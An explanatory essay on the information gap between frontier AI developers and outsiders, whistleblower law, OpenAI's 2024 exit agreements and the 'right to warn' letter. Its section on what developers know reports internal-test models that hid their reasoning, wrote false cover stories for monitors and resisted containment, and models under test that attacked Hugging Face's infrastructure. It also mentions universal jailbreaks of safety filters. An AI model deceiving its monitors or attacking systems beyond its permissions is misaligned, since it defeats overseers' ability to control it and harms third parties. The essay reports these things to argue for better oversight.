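# Information asymmetry between AI developers and outside observers, and the case for a right to warn

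## What outsiders cannot see, and what whistleblower law covers

Frontier AI developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They test their models before releasing them, and they never release some of them, so they know a good deal about their systems that regulators, legislators, outside researchers and the public cannot find out. This is the information gap, which economists call information asymmetry and have studied since the 1970s, at first in the markets for used cars and insurance.

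Employees of AI companies have information that outsiders lack, and one proposal for narrowing that gap is a right to warn. The phrase comes from an open letter that AI company staff published in 2024. The right would let current and former employees raise risk-related concerns outside the company without punishment. A risk-related concern here means a reasoned claim that an AI system is causing harm or could cause it, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Most of the legal difficulty is that a dangerous AI system may not break any law, while American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report violations of particular laws.

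### What a developer knows

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list what outsiders would need to learn about the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of the models a company uses for its own work. The list includes how long a model works without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), what share of the changes to the company's training pipeline a human expert reviews, whether the company has tried to make a model fool its own monitors, and how far ahead of the public models the internal one is at tasks such as breaking into computers. Staff can look up the answers or run a test to get them, while outsiders mostly have to wait for someone to tell them.

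Outsiders may also not know about incidents and disagreements inside the company. If a model misbehaves during an internal test, there may be no trace of it outside the company. A published risk assessment gives the company's conclusion, but usually not the objections of engineers who interpreted the same results differently.

The information gap is widest for models that a company uses but does not sell. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that users, researchers and journalists produce evidence about a public product whether or not its maker cooperates, but they have no access to a model that only staff use. Internal models may also be riskier than public ones. Companies keep "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for research, and they can let an internal model edit code or start a training run, which a customer's chatbot cannot do.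 Kwon and Casper contrast internal deployment with nuclear plants, where American regulators have on-site inspectors with live monitoring data.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story of 24 November 2026, gives some idea of what outsiders may be missing. It reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were arguing over whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some insiders thought the control problem could be fixed, while others wanted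 the companies to stop training new models.

In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson cited a delay in training a recent model while the company improved security. In the remarks Mills quotes, neither spokesperson disputed the account of the tests.

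An outsider can't do much with this, because the people who described the tests are anonymous and a reader cannot learn which tests they meant, how often the models misbehaved or how many colleagues would disagree. Still, two dozen sources is a lot for one story, and some of the alarm is on the record. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, on executives and senior researchers who soften their language for the press: "I hear the same people express fear privately". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Such private fear suggests that these companies' public statements are a poor guide to what their staff believe, though it does not prove that a model is dangerous.

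### How information gets out

Outsiders learn about a developer's systems by roughly six routes.

- The company publishes. In August 2026 Anthropic's own risk report revealed an unreleased "Model 2", which staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) recounted. The company decides what goes into such a report and what stays out.
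- A law makes the company report. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, large developers must send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. Kwon and Casper, who examined both laws as they stood in January 2026, point out that these are confidential summaries without the underlying test data, and that the state has no independent means of checking them.
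- Independent evaluators look for themselves. These are outside organisations that examine a developer's models or safety practices and report their own conclusions. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safety filters, and the testers found, among other flaws, "universal jailbreaks", meaning prompts that defeat the filters across the board. Evaluators need the company's consent, though, and they need its staff to talk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees with confidentiality agreements, contracts not to reveal a company's non-public information, may fear breaching them when they speak to a reviewer.
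- A court or agency compels disclosure, typically with a subpoena, an order to produce documents or testimony that carries penalties for refusal. A federal bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Someone has to know what to ask for, and whom to ask.
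- Victims and outside researchers make their own discoveries. Models under internal test attacked the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, one of the episodes that Fortune (2026) linked to growing scrutiny of the industry. The victim of an attack holds evidence that the developer does not control, but only once the attack has happened.
- Employees tell someone. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, gives the example of Christopher Wylie, who exposed the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's harvesting of some 50 million Facebook profiles. Wylie risked liability for breaking non-disclosure agreements, and a series of federal inquiries followed.

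A regulator who lacks this information has trouble choosing which companies and systems to examine, writing rules that fit them, and noticing when somebody breaks the rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, argues that officials can tell whether further rules are necessary if they know what developers already do about safety, and can send their limited enforcement staff where they are needed if they know how a particular developer behaves.

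Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in choosing targets. An agency normally establishes that a company falls under its authority and then compels the company to disclose information. To establish authority over an internal model, the agency would need to know how much computing power went into training it, what it can do and what the company uses it for, but it cannot demand those facts until it has established authority. Under the federal bill, they note, a company could run a highly capable internal system for years, in breach of its duty to take part in evaluations, and nobody would detect the breach unless a whistleblower came forward or the company released the system.

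Bommasani and colleagues offer the oil industry as a precedent. ExxonMobil researchers modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. The AI case looks worse because governments could have obtained similar climate projections from university scientists, but universities cannot repeat a developer's experiments on a model they cannot obtain.

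### Why companies do not simply publish

A company with a safe product has a reason to advertise its safety. Economists once concluded from this that, under certain conditions, even companies with unsafe products will disclose, because staying silent would suggest that their products are unsafe. This is called the unravelling argument.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses boxes of apples to show why a seller who cannot lie will disclose quality. Buyers know only that a box holds between zero and a hundred apples. The seller knows the exact number and may be vague about it but may not lie. A seller with three apples does better by announcing "at least three" than by staying silent. Buyers therefore take silence to mean an empty box and "at least six" to mean exactly six, so the seller might as well tell the truth. Milgrom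 (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, applied the same reasoning to any interested party trying to persuade a decision-maker, including a regulated firm facing a regulator. Milgrom explicitly assumed that communication costs nothing and that the regulator can detect any withholding.

Suppose three AI labs each privately know how risky their best model is, and the scores are 1, 5 and 9, with 9 the most dangerous. Outsiders know the three scores but not which lab has which. While all three labs stay silent, outsiders judge each at the average, (1 + 5 + 9) / 3 = 5. This makes the safest lab look far riskier than it is, so it publishes its 1. Outsiders now know that the two silent labs hold the 5 and the 9, and they judge both at (5 + 9) / 2 = 7. The middle lab, which had nothing to gain from publishing when it was judged at 5, now publishes too. Outsiders then know that the last lab has the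 9 even if it stays silent, so every lab's score is revealed without a regulator requiring disclosure.

The safest lab might, however, have a good reason for secrecy. Its test report could explain how its safeguards work, for example, which an attacker could use. This lab then stays silent whatever outsiders think of it. If the middle lab publishes its 5, outsiders judge the remaining two at (1 + 9) / 2 = 5. If the middle lab stays silent too, they judge all three at 5. The middle lab is judged at 5 either way, so it gains nothing by publishing. The most dangerous lab is also judged to be average, because outsiders cannot distinguish its silence from the safest lab's legitimate secrecy.

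A milder obstacle also stops the process partway. Suppose every lab that publishes loses the equivalent of three points through leaked know-how or staff time. The safest lab still publishes, because doing so improves its standing by four points. The middle lab would then gain only two, so it stays silent, and outsiders presume that both it and the lab with the 9 score 7.

Charnock and colleagues mention several such reasons: figures on computing use can reveal research strategy, details of safeguards can help adversaries (or a misaligned model) evade them, and news of a big shift of computing power to internal work could push rivals to speed up. They think companies could avoid most of the damage by publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or auditors in confidence. That seems right for trade secrets, meaning non-public information that has commercial value because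 rivals lack it and that its owner takes steps to protect. But as they concede, it doesn't help a company that worries the regulator will dislike the details.

Ding (2026) built a formal model of the worry about rivals in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. In it, a lab finds verifiable evidence that its AI model has a dangerous ability. A public warning lets defenders prepare, which also benefits the lab. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so a rival may infer from the warning that it is falling behind, and accelerate. The lab warns only when *k* ≤ *b* − *Kx*, where *k* is its cost of reporting, *b* its benefit from warning, *x* the probability that the rival accelerates in response, and *K* the lab's loss if that happens. *K* is larger for an advanced lab because its lead is more valuable. Outsiders cannot infer from silence that a lab is withholding a finding,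 because a lab that has found nothing is also silent, so Milgrom's condition about detecting withholding is not met.

In an invented example, *k* is spread evenly between 0 and 10, *b* is 3.2, and *K* is 4 for advanced labs and 1 for the rest. Advanced labs produce 60% of the dangerous findings, and accelerating benefits the rival only if there is at least a 40% chance that a warning came from an advanced lab. In equilibrium, the rival accelerates after half of all warnings. Advanced labs report (3.2 − 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 12% of their dangerous findings and the others report (3.2 − 1 × 0.5) / 10 = 27%, so outsiders hear least from the labs whose findings they most need. If a government subsidy raises *b* to 4.8, the two rates rise to 18% and about 40%, but the rival accelerates after three-quarters of warnings.

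This is theory, and the evidence for it is thin. Ding's leading example is Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding serious software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's chief executive described the warning as "fear-based marketing". Ding grants that public records cannot establish whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Ding's theoretical model does support the suggestion of Charnock and colleagues, because adding a confidential reporting channel alongside the public one sharply reduces how often a public warning provokes the rival.

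Even where nobody has a reason for secrecy, unravelling requires an audience that assumes the worst when information is withheld, and real audiences often don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Sellers' failure to disclose as the theory predicts was already familiar by 2010, when Dranove and Jin organised part of their literature review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, around explaining it.

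Grossman's result on disclosure covers claims that a third party can easily check, such as the number of apples in a box. He sets aside claims like a doctor's "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". For now, a developer's statement that its model is acceptably safe is closer to the doctor's claim. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that AI evaluation still lacked a rigorous science.

### What whistleblower law protects

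Whistleblower law addresses the information gap by forbidding retaliation against insiders who disclose what they know. Retaliation includes dismissing or demoting them, suing them, or taking away their equity, the company shares that make up much of the pay at many AI firms. The law protects a disclosure only if its content, its recipient and the person making it all qualify. An employee may lose protection by reporting covered wrongdoing to a journalist instead of a government agency. A contractor may have no protection even when reporting to the agency, because some laws cover only employees.

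Whistleblowers are sometimes wrong, and most laws allow for this by requiring only reasonable belief. A bank analyst who has good grounds for reporting suspected fraud, for example, is protected even if the transactions turn out to be lawful. The standard suits large technical organisations, where hardly anyone has all the facts when deciding whether to speak.

Suppose the bank dismisses the analyst a month later and cites poor performance. The analyst now faces an information gap too, because the evidence of the real motive is in the bank's files and its managers' heads. The law usually addresses this by shifting the burden of proof. The analyst must first show that the report contributed to the dismissal, perhaps from the timing or a manager's message. The bank must then prove that it would have dismissed the analyst anyway. Many federal statutes require "clear and convincing" proof of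 this, a higher standard than in ordinary civil cases.

Legal protection alone does not produce disclosures. Kwon and Casper observe that an insider must recognise a problem, understand why a regulator would care, and then accept career risks that legal protection does not remove. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They recommend supplementing protection with financial rewards, anonymous reporting, advice for people who are still deciding, and an adequately staffed office to receive reports. Because these whistleblowers all came forward, their cases are weaker evidence about what keeps others quiet.

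For AI staff in the United States, the larger obstacle is that legal protection depends on what they disclose. In nearly every state, an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason that no law forbids. Congress has added exceptions subject by subject, with separate statutes protecting people who report securities fraud, aviation hazards or nuclear safety violations. Some state laws are broader and cover reports of any illegal act, but they don't cover reports of conduct that is dangerous and legal. This arrangement works tolerably in heavily regulated industries, where most dangerous conduct breaks some rule, but few rules apply to frontier AI. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may clearly pose a risk and yet violate no existing law.

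The law for federal employees already protects disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even when no law has been broken. Congress extended similar protection to government contractors in a 2013 pilot programme and made it permanent in 2016, so it may reach some AI company staff who work on government contracts. However, a whistleblower may find it hard to show that a danger from AI is "specific". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that experts disagree about the risks of powerful AI and can hardly say in advance what form a danger will take or when it will arrive. The paper cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That would cover an employee who has seen a worrying test result but cannot say what it will lead to. However, courts would have to judge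 whether a belief about an unprecedented technology was reasonable, even though experts disagree.

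## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 "right to warn" letter

A contract can keep employees quiet long before a court considers whether their concerns were reasonable. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to agree never to criticise the company and told them they could lose their equity if they refused. Soon after the press reported these terms, thirteen current and former AI company employees published the open letter that gave the right to warn its name, and whistleblowers complained to a federal regulator about OpenAI's contracts.

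### The exit agreements

Equity at a technology company vests, or becomes the employee's own, on a schedule in the employment contract. People in Silicon Valley generally think of vested equity like salary already paid. In its exit papers, OpenAI treated it as something the company could still take away.

The news site Vox broke the story of OpenAI's exit agreements on 17 May 2024, and Willison (2024) quoted its report the same day. The exit papers included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company, even with true and public information. The agreement also forbade signers from acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who declined to sign it, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

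Vox published some of the documents the following week. One letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted when people asked for more time to have it reviewed. In return for signing, employees received only equity they had already earned. After one former employee refused to sign and found a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat, telling him he could keep his equity but might not be able to sell it.

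That was nearly as bad, because OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange and staff could sell them only at tender offers, the occasional sales that the company organised. A former employee whom OpenAI excluded from these would own valuable shares but have no way to sell them. *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the affair, quotes CNBC's reporting that in at least two tender offers former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell $10 million.

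Daniel Kokotajlo was one of the few who refused. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he stood to lose at nearly $2 million, and TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* gives about the same figure. Kokotajlo found the equity hard to value but thought it was probably at least 85 percent of his family's net worth.

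Despite its price, his refusal gave him only limited freedom to speak. After leaving, he was still bound by the duty of confidentiality he had accepted when he joined OpenAI, so he could say he thought the company was reckless but not reveal the internal facts that had led him to think so.

### What OpenAI withdrew

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in the documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

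Vox then found Kwon's signature on a separation letter that contained the 60-day condition. It also found Altman's signature on the April 2023 incorporation documents of the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Those documents gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel equity or block its sale. Executives sometimes sign papers they have not read closely, so the signatures do not prove that Altman knew about the terms. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to staff about what he knew of the company's practices (Fortune, 2025).

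Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI wrote to its former employees on 23 May that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. OpenAI also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from the clauses they had signed. The exception was mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Vox reporter Kelsey Piper thought that this exception covered OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had come from OpenAI. If so, some of the best-informed people were still bound by their agreements.

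Some of the release emails said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is a weaker promise than cancelling it. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and runs METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, pointed out that the original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both parties, so an email might have no legal effect. Jeremy Schlatter, an early employee, was released from the ban on criticism but not from the ban on mentioning that ban, and asked OpenAI's permission before telling anyone. Still, Piper was confident that the retraction was real. About half a dozen former employees she had been in touch with before the change all told her afterwards that OpenAI had released them.

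The power over share sales was harder to settle. In a July letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five senators asked OpenAI to remove any other terms that could penalise critics, for example by excluding them from tender offers. OpenAI replied on 31 July that it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, except mutual ones, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reported. On tender offers, it only repeated that it had never cancelled vested equity. In May it had told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else, and that it did not expect this to change.

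### The complaint to the SEC

Some of OpenAI's contracts may also have been illegal. In July 2024 the press obtained a letter to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, the letter came from "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers who had filed a formal complaint. Their lawyer alleged that the agreements had prohibited staff from telling the SEC about violations of securities law. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) adds that staff allegedly had to waive any right to the SEC's awards for useful tips.

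The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, published in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. Under the rule, nobody may "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This includes "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement", with an exception for some information that lawyers hold about their clients. According to *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, a guide by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblower, the contractor Kellogg Brown & Root was the first company to pay a penalty over such an agreement, in the amount of $130,000.

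Because a threat is enough to break the rule, OpenAI could not defend itself simply by pointing out that it had never taken anyone's equity. Whether it broke the rule depends on whether its agreements impeded reports to the SEC in particular. Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports that a spokesperson said the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency. But a departing employee who has a week to sign a severe contract may not look for that policy, or trust it over the contract.

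Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator who has long campaigned for whistleblowers, wrote an open letter to Altman requesting copies of the revised agreements (Grassley, 2024). He also wanted to know how many times since 2023 employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had permitted each disclosure. By then, his staff had already asked for records twice, and OpenAI had not supplied them.

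Even a successful complaint would have helped only some of OpenAI's staff. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) described the contracts as preventing employees from raising concerns about AI safety, but Rule 21F-17 is about securities. Employees can use it if they think the company lied to investors about its safety testing, but probably not if they think a model is dangerous and the company has told investors nothing false. The rule also doesn't cover conversations with journalists or with agencies other than the SEC.

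### The letter and its four principles

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) called for something much broader. The letter appeared on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released its former staff. Of its thirteen signatories, eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name and six anonymously. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. The fifth current employee, Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

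The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles. *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, a commentary by the signatory and former OpenAI employee William Saunders, sets out which information each principle covers and illustrates it with an imaginary company, AICorp, and an employee called Eve. The table pairs the principles with examples from the commentary, which offers no good example for principle 1.

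| What the company promises | Information covered | Good example | Bad example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and no loss of vested pay for such criticism | Public information and personal opinions | None | OpenAI threatens to cancel the equity of departing staff who will not sign |
| 2. A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Confidential information related to a concern | A report goes simultaneously to every director, a relevant regulator and a government body with technical expertise | A phone line goes to one director, who can identify the caller and keep the matter quiet |
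| 3. A culture of open criticism, in which staff may also speak to the public | Confidential information related to a concern, except trade secrets and other intellectual property | AICorp encourages staff to post every month about how its safety work is going, including the failures | AICorp invites such posts, then quietly reprimands anyone who writes a negative one |
| 4. No retaliation for sharing confidential information publicly after other processes have failed | All confidential information related to a concern | Eve reports a concern, hears nothing within the promised 30 days, and tells a reporter as little as she needs to | Eve ignores a working process and posts a rant that includes intellectual property |

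Companies often define confidential information as everything about them that is not public. If managers say in meetings that they do not care whether their system makes fair decisions, an employee who repeats this outside the company breaks a confidentiality agreement, even though the remark would not help a rival build anything. Under principle 3, the employee could repeat it, and the company could still protect its trade secrets.

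Principle 2 allows trade secrets relevant to a concern to be shared outside the company, but only with recipients who must keep them confidential. Saunders wants the recipient to be an independent organisation that the company cannot pressure to play down problems. Without revealing details, it could publicly announce that several employees had reported concerns about a particular issue and that the company was not behaving responsibly.

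Saunders also gives examples of employees who abuse the principles and get no protection from them. One sends unrelated trade secrets through a whistleblower form, hoping somebody will leak them, and another uses the monthly safety posts to complain about her manager.

OpenAI's concessions in May largely satisfied principle 1 but did little to address the others. Barnes explained that they mattered less than the publicity suggested, because any criticism based on what someone saw inside a lab already breaches a confidentiality agreement. A non-disparagement clause therefore adds a restriction only on criticism based on public information.

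### The argument, premise by premise

The signatories' reasoning fits into six premises and a conclusion.

1. AI companies hold non-public information about the risks of their systems.
2. They have financial motives to avoid oversight, and their own governance is not enough to overcome these motives.
3. They have only weak duties to share the information.
4. Current and former employees know some of it.
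5. Confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation stop those employees from speaking.
6. Ordinary whistleblower law protects reports of illegal conduct, while many AI risks are legal.

Therefore companies should promise to let employees raise risk-related concerns outside the company, and in the last resort in public.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI companies know things that outsiders don't, and an example emerged within weeks of the letter. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had "squeezed" safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to meet a launch date in May. The public learned of this from employees. OpenAI's spokesperson denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Companies now use powerful models internally, so there is probably more for outsiders to know than there was in 2024.

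OpenAI's history supports the doubts about corporate governance. A nonprofit board controlled the company so that safety could prevail over profit. In November 2023 that board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. The vast majority of employees then threatened to quit, Altman returned within days, and most of the board left. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, which recounts these events, notes that the employees held equity that could be worth millions if OpenAI behaved like an ordinary startup. This is also a problem for the letter, because it relies on employees to raise concerns, and they have much the same financial motive as the company.

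The signatories wrote that companies could not "all be relied upon" to share information voluntarily. That would be true if even one company withheld information, so they were not claiming that every company with a motive to avoid oversight hides what it knows.

Companies' duty to share information has changed more than anything else since 2024. The letter's signatories described companies' obligations to share information with governments as weak, and with civil society as non-existent. California and New York have since begun to require reports on internal models, but only as confidential summaries, so the signatories' description is less accurate than it was, though much of it still holds.

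Employees know things that outsiders do not, but each knows only a part. A researcher may see a model fail a test without hearing that another team has fixed the problem. In the newspaper interview that accompanied the letter, Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. Secondhand knowledge like this justifies asking somebody to investigate, but it is a poor basis for publicly accusing a company of wrongdoing. That is a good reason to have experts receive reports and look into them first.

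The pressures that silence employees have changed too, though perhaps not for the better. OpenAI gave up most of its non-disparagement agreements, and with them its most visible threat, but confidentiality agreements remain. Barnes never worried much about her equity, but she had signed an agreement and wanted to be known for keeping her agreements, so that labs would trust her with confidential information. She also lists pressures outside any contract: a lab can become less keen to collaborate with a critic, enforce its rules more strictly against them, or make life harder for their friends who still work there.

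Outsiders cannot easily measure how much employees fear speaking out. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter withheld their names, which suggests that they expected trouble, but they were a tiny part of the staff. Later accounts also suggest fear. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter written after OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining staff judge for themselves whether it was.

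The letter's legal premise was slightly overstated even in 2024, because federal employees and some government contractors were already protected when they warned of dangers that broke no law. Since then, California has begun protecting certain AI workers who warn of catastrophic risks, and Congress is considering a broader federal law. Most private employees still lack protection if they warn of something dangerous but legal, which is the gap the signatories described.

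Together, the premises make a strong case that someone outside the company should hear what its employees know, but they don't show that the public has to hear it. The signatories base their argument on the absence of "effective government oversight", so a capable regulator with a confidential channel would remove much of the case for telling the public.

The letter's request also seems inconsistent, because the signatories do not trust companies to share information voluntarily but ask them to promise voluntarily not to punish people who share it. Saunders accepts that the proposals are principles, not laws, and says they show the direction that laws and company policies should take. Just as OpenAI wrote its threats into contracts, a company could make the promise binding by writing it into employment contracts.

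### When going public is justified

The letter is about how companies should treat people who speak out. Whether an employee is morally justified in doing so is an older question, and the best-known answer comes from Richard De George, an American business ethicist. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his rule for engineers and other workers in large corporations who have safety concerns about a product. They may go public if three conditions hold:

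1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. they have told their superiors;
3. having got no satisfaction, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

They are obliged to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. they have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer;
5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

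Principle 4 and De George's first three conditions both make going public a last resort, but an employee could satisfy one test and fail the other. For example, an employee might believe that a model's safeguards against helping to build weapons do not work, at a company whose only reporting channel is a hotline run by its own lawyers. Under principle 4, the employee could go straight to a newspaper, because the company has no adequate anonymous process. De George's conditions would require the employee to tell a manager first, then try the hotline, and then approach the board.

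De George's route gives the company a chance to correct the problem, or the employee's misunderstanding of it, but it also reveals who is complaining. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on an OpenAI team studying how to control superhuman AI, says he received a formal warning for sharing a memo about poor security with the board. When OpenAI later dismissed him, he says, it told him that the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. The company's official reason was that he had leaked information. Mowshowitz, who relates this, stresses that it is only Aschenbrenner's side of the story. If it is accurate, Aschenbrenner met De George's requirement to go as far as the board and lost his job for it. The letter's anonymous process is meant to protect employees from such retaliation.

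The two tests also set different thresholds for harm. A risk-related concern can be about any harm, while De George requires the harm to be serious. His wording has also varied. In the version that TU Delft teaches, the organisation "will" do serious harm, which hardly anyone warning about future AI could show. *The De George Criteria*, a teaching page on computing ethics, instead requires a "substantial threat" of harm. That suits AI much better, since most of the concerns are about what a system might do.

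Under De George's rule, AI employees will often be allowed to speak out but will rarely have a duty to, so those who stay silent have not necessarily done wrong. The documents they would need as evidence are usually confidential, and collecting them may break a contract. Experts disagree about many of the risks, so there may be no evidence that would convince every impartial observer. Employees can also seldom know whether publicity would stop a company from releasing a model.

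A right to warn would therefore protect people who decide to speak without requiring anyone to do so. For the most extreme cases, Mowshowitz prefers "a duty to warn, rather than a right to warn". He argues that if the danger is bad enough, an employee should break the rules and accept the punishment, and others can decide afterwards whether to be lenient. The prospect of punishment would certainly discourage trivial leaks, but how much it deters someone depends on their savings and nerve, which have little to do with the quality of their evidence. A cautious engineer with three children might keep quiet about a damning test result, while a rich colleague might call a reporter about a hunch.

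### Thin evidence, trust and secrets

Platformer complained on the day the letter appeared that the signatories had offered few details and no dramatic revelations. It said that people who sign such letters rarely connect their fears to particular products or decisions. It expected the letter to reassure readers who already worried about AI, and sceptics to see it as more warnings without evidence.

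Platformer also suggested a reply, which is that the signatories' contracts forbade them to say more. This is a fair explanation, but it isn't evidence that they had something alarming to say, because people with nothing to report would be just as vague. Nanda said that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers, and that he had signed partly to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI. The letter's argument doesn't depend on a hidden scandal, and the letter doesn't show whether OpenAI was reckless in 2024.

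Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, had a more serious complaint. He accepted that some form of whistleblower protection has to exist, but thought the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential information on their own judgement, and that such disclosures could be "outright dangerous". He did not explain the danger, but leaked details of safeguards or training methods could help attackers and less careful competitors.

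Achiam also worried that a right to warn would damage trust inside the labs. He said their leaders had long let staff talk publicly about the risk of catastrophe, on the one condition that they kept confidential information to themselves. If safety researchers claimed a right to disclose it, he feared, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. The people best placed to notice a danger would then know less about it, which would widen the information gap inside the company.

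Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed, citing her own experience. Colleagues had asked for her views on the ethics of launches, knowing that she might delay or stop a launch, because they did not want to launch with a serious problem and trusted her to be reasonable. Achiam and Askell may both be right about their own companies. But Askell was describing objections raised inside the company, while Achiam was worried about people who might talk to a journalist afterwards.

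The letter's main answer to him is the order it proposes for reporting concerns. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees would have to begin with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and go to the public only if that fails. Even then, they should not release confidential information unnecessarily. Jacob Hilton, another signatory, described the aim as protecting people who disclose concerns "responsibly".

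Still, the letter leaves employees to judge whether a process is adequate and whether it has failed. In June 2024 the signatories clearly thought that no adequate process existed, so under their own rule employees could already take their concerns to the press. Saunders's 30-day deadline would make failure easier to recognise, but a company could reply with a refusal just before the deadline, and the employee would again have to decide whether the process had failed.

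Achiam suggested a narrower letter that would protect only discussion of risk that disclosed no confidential material. This would have avoided most of the danger he described, but it would have amounted to little more than principle 1. Outsiders would have heard more opinions from employees without learning the facts behind them.

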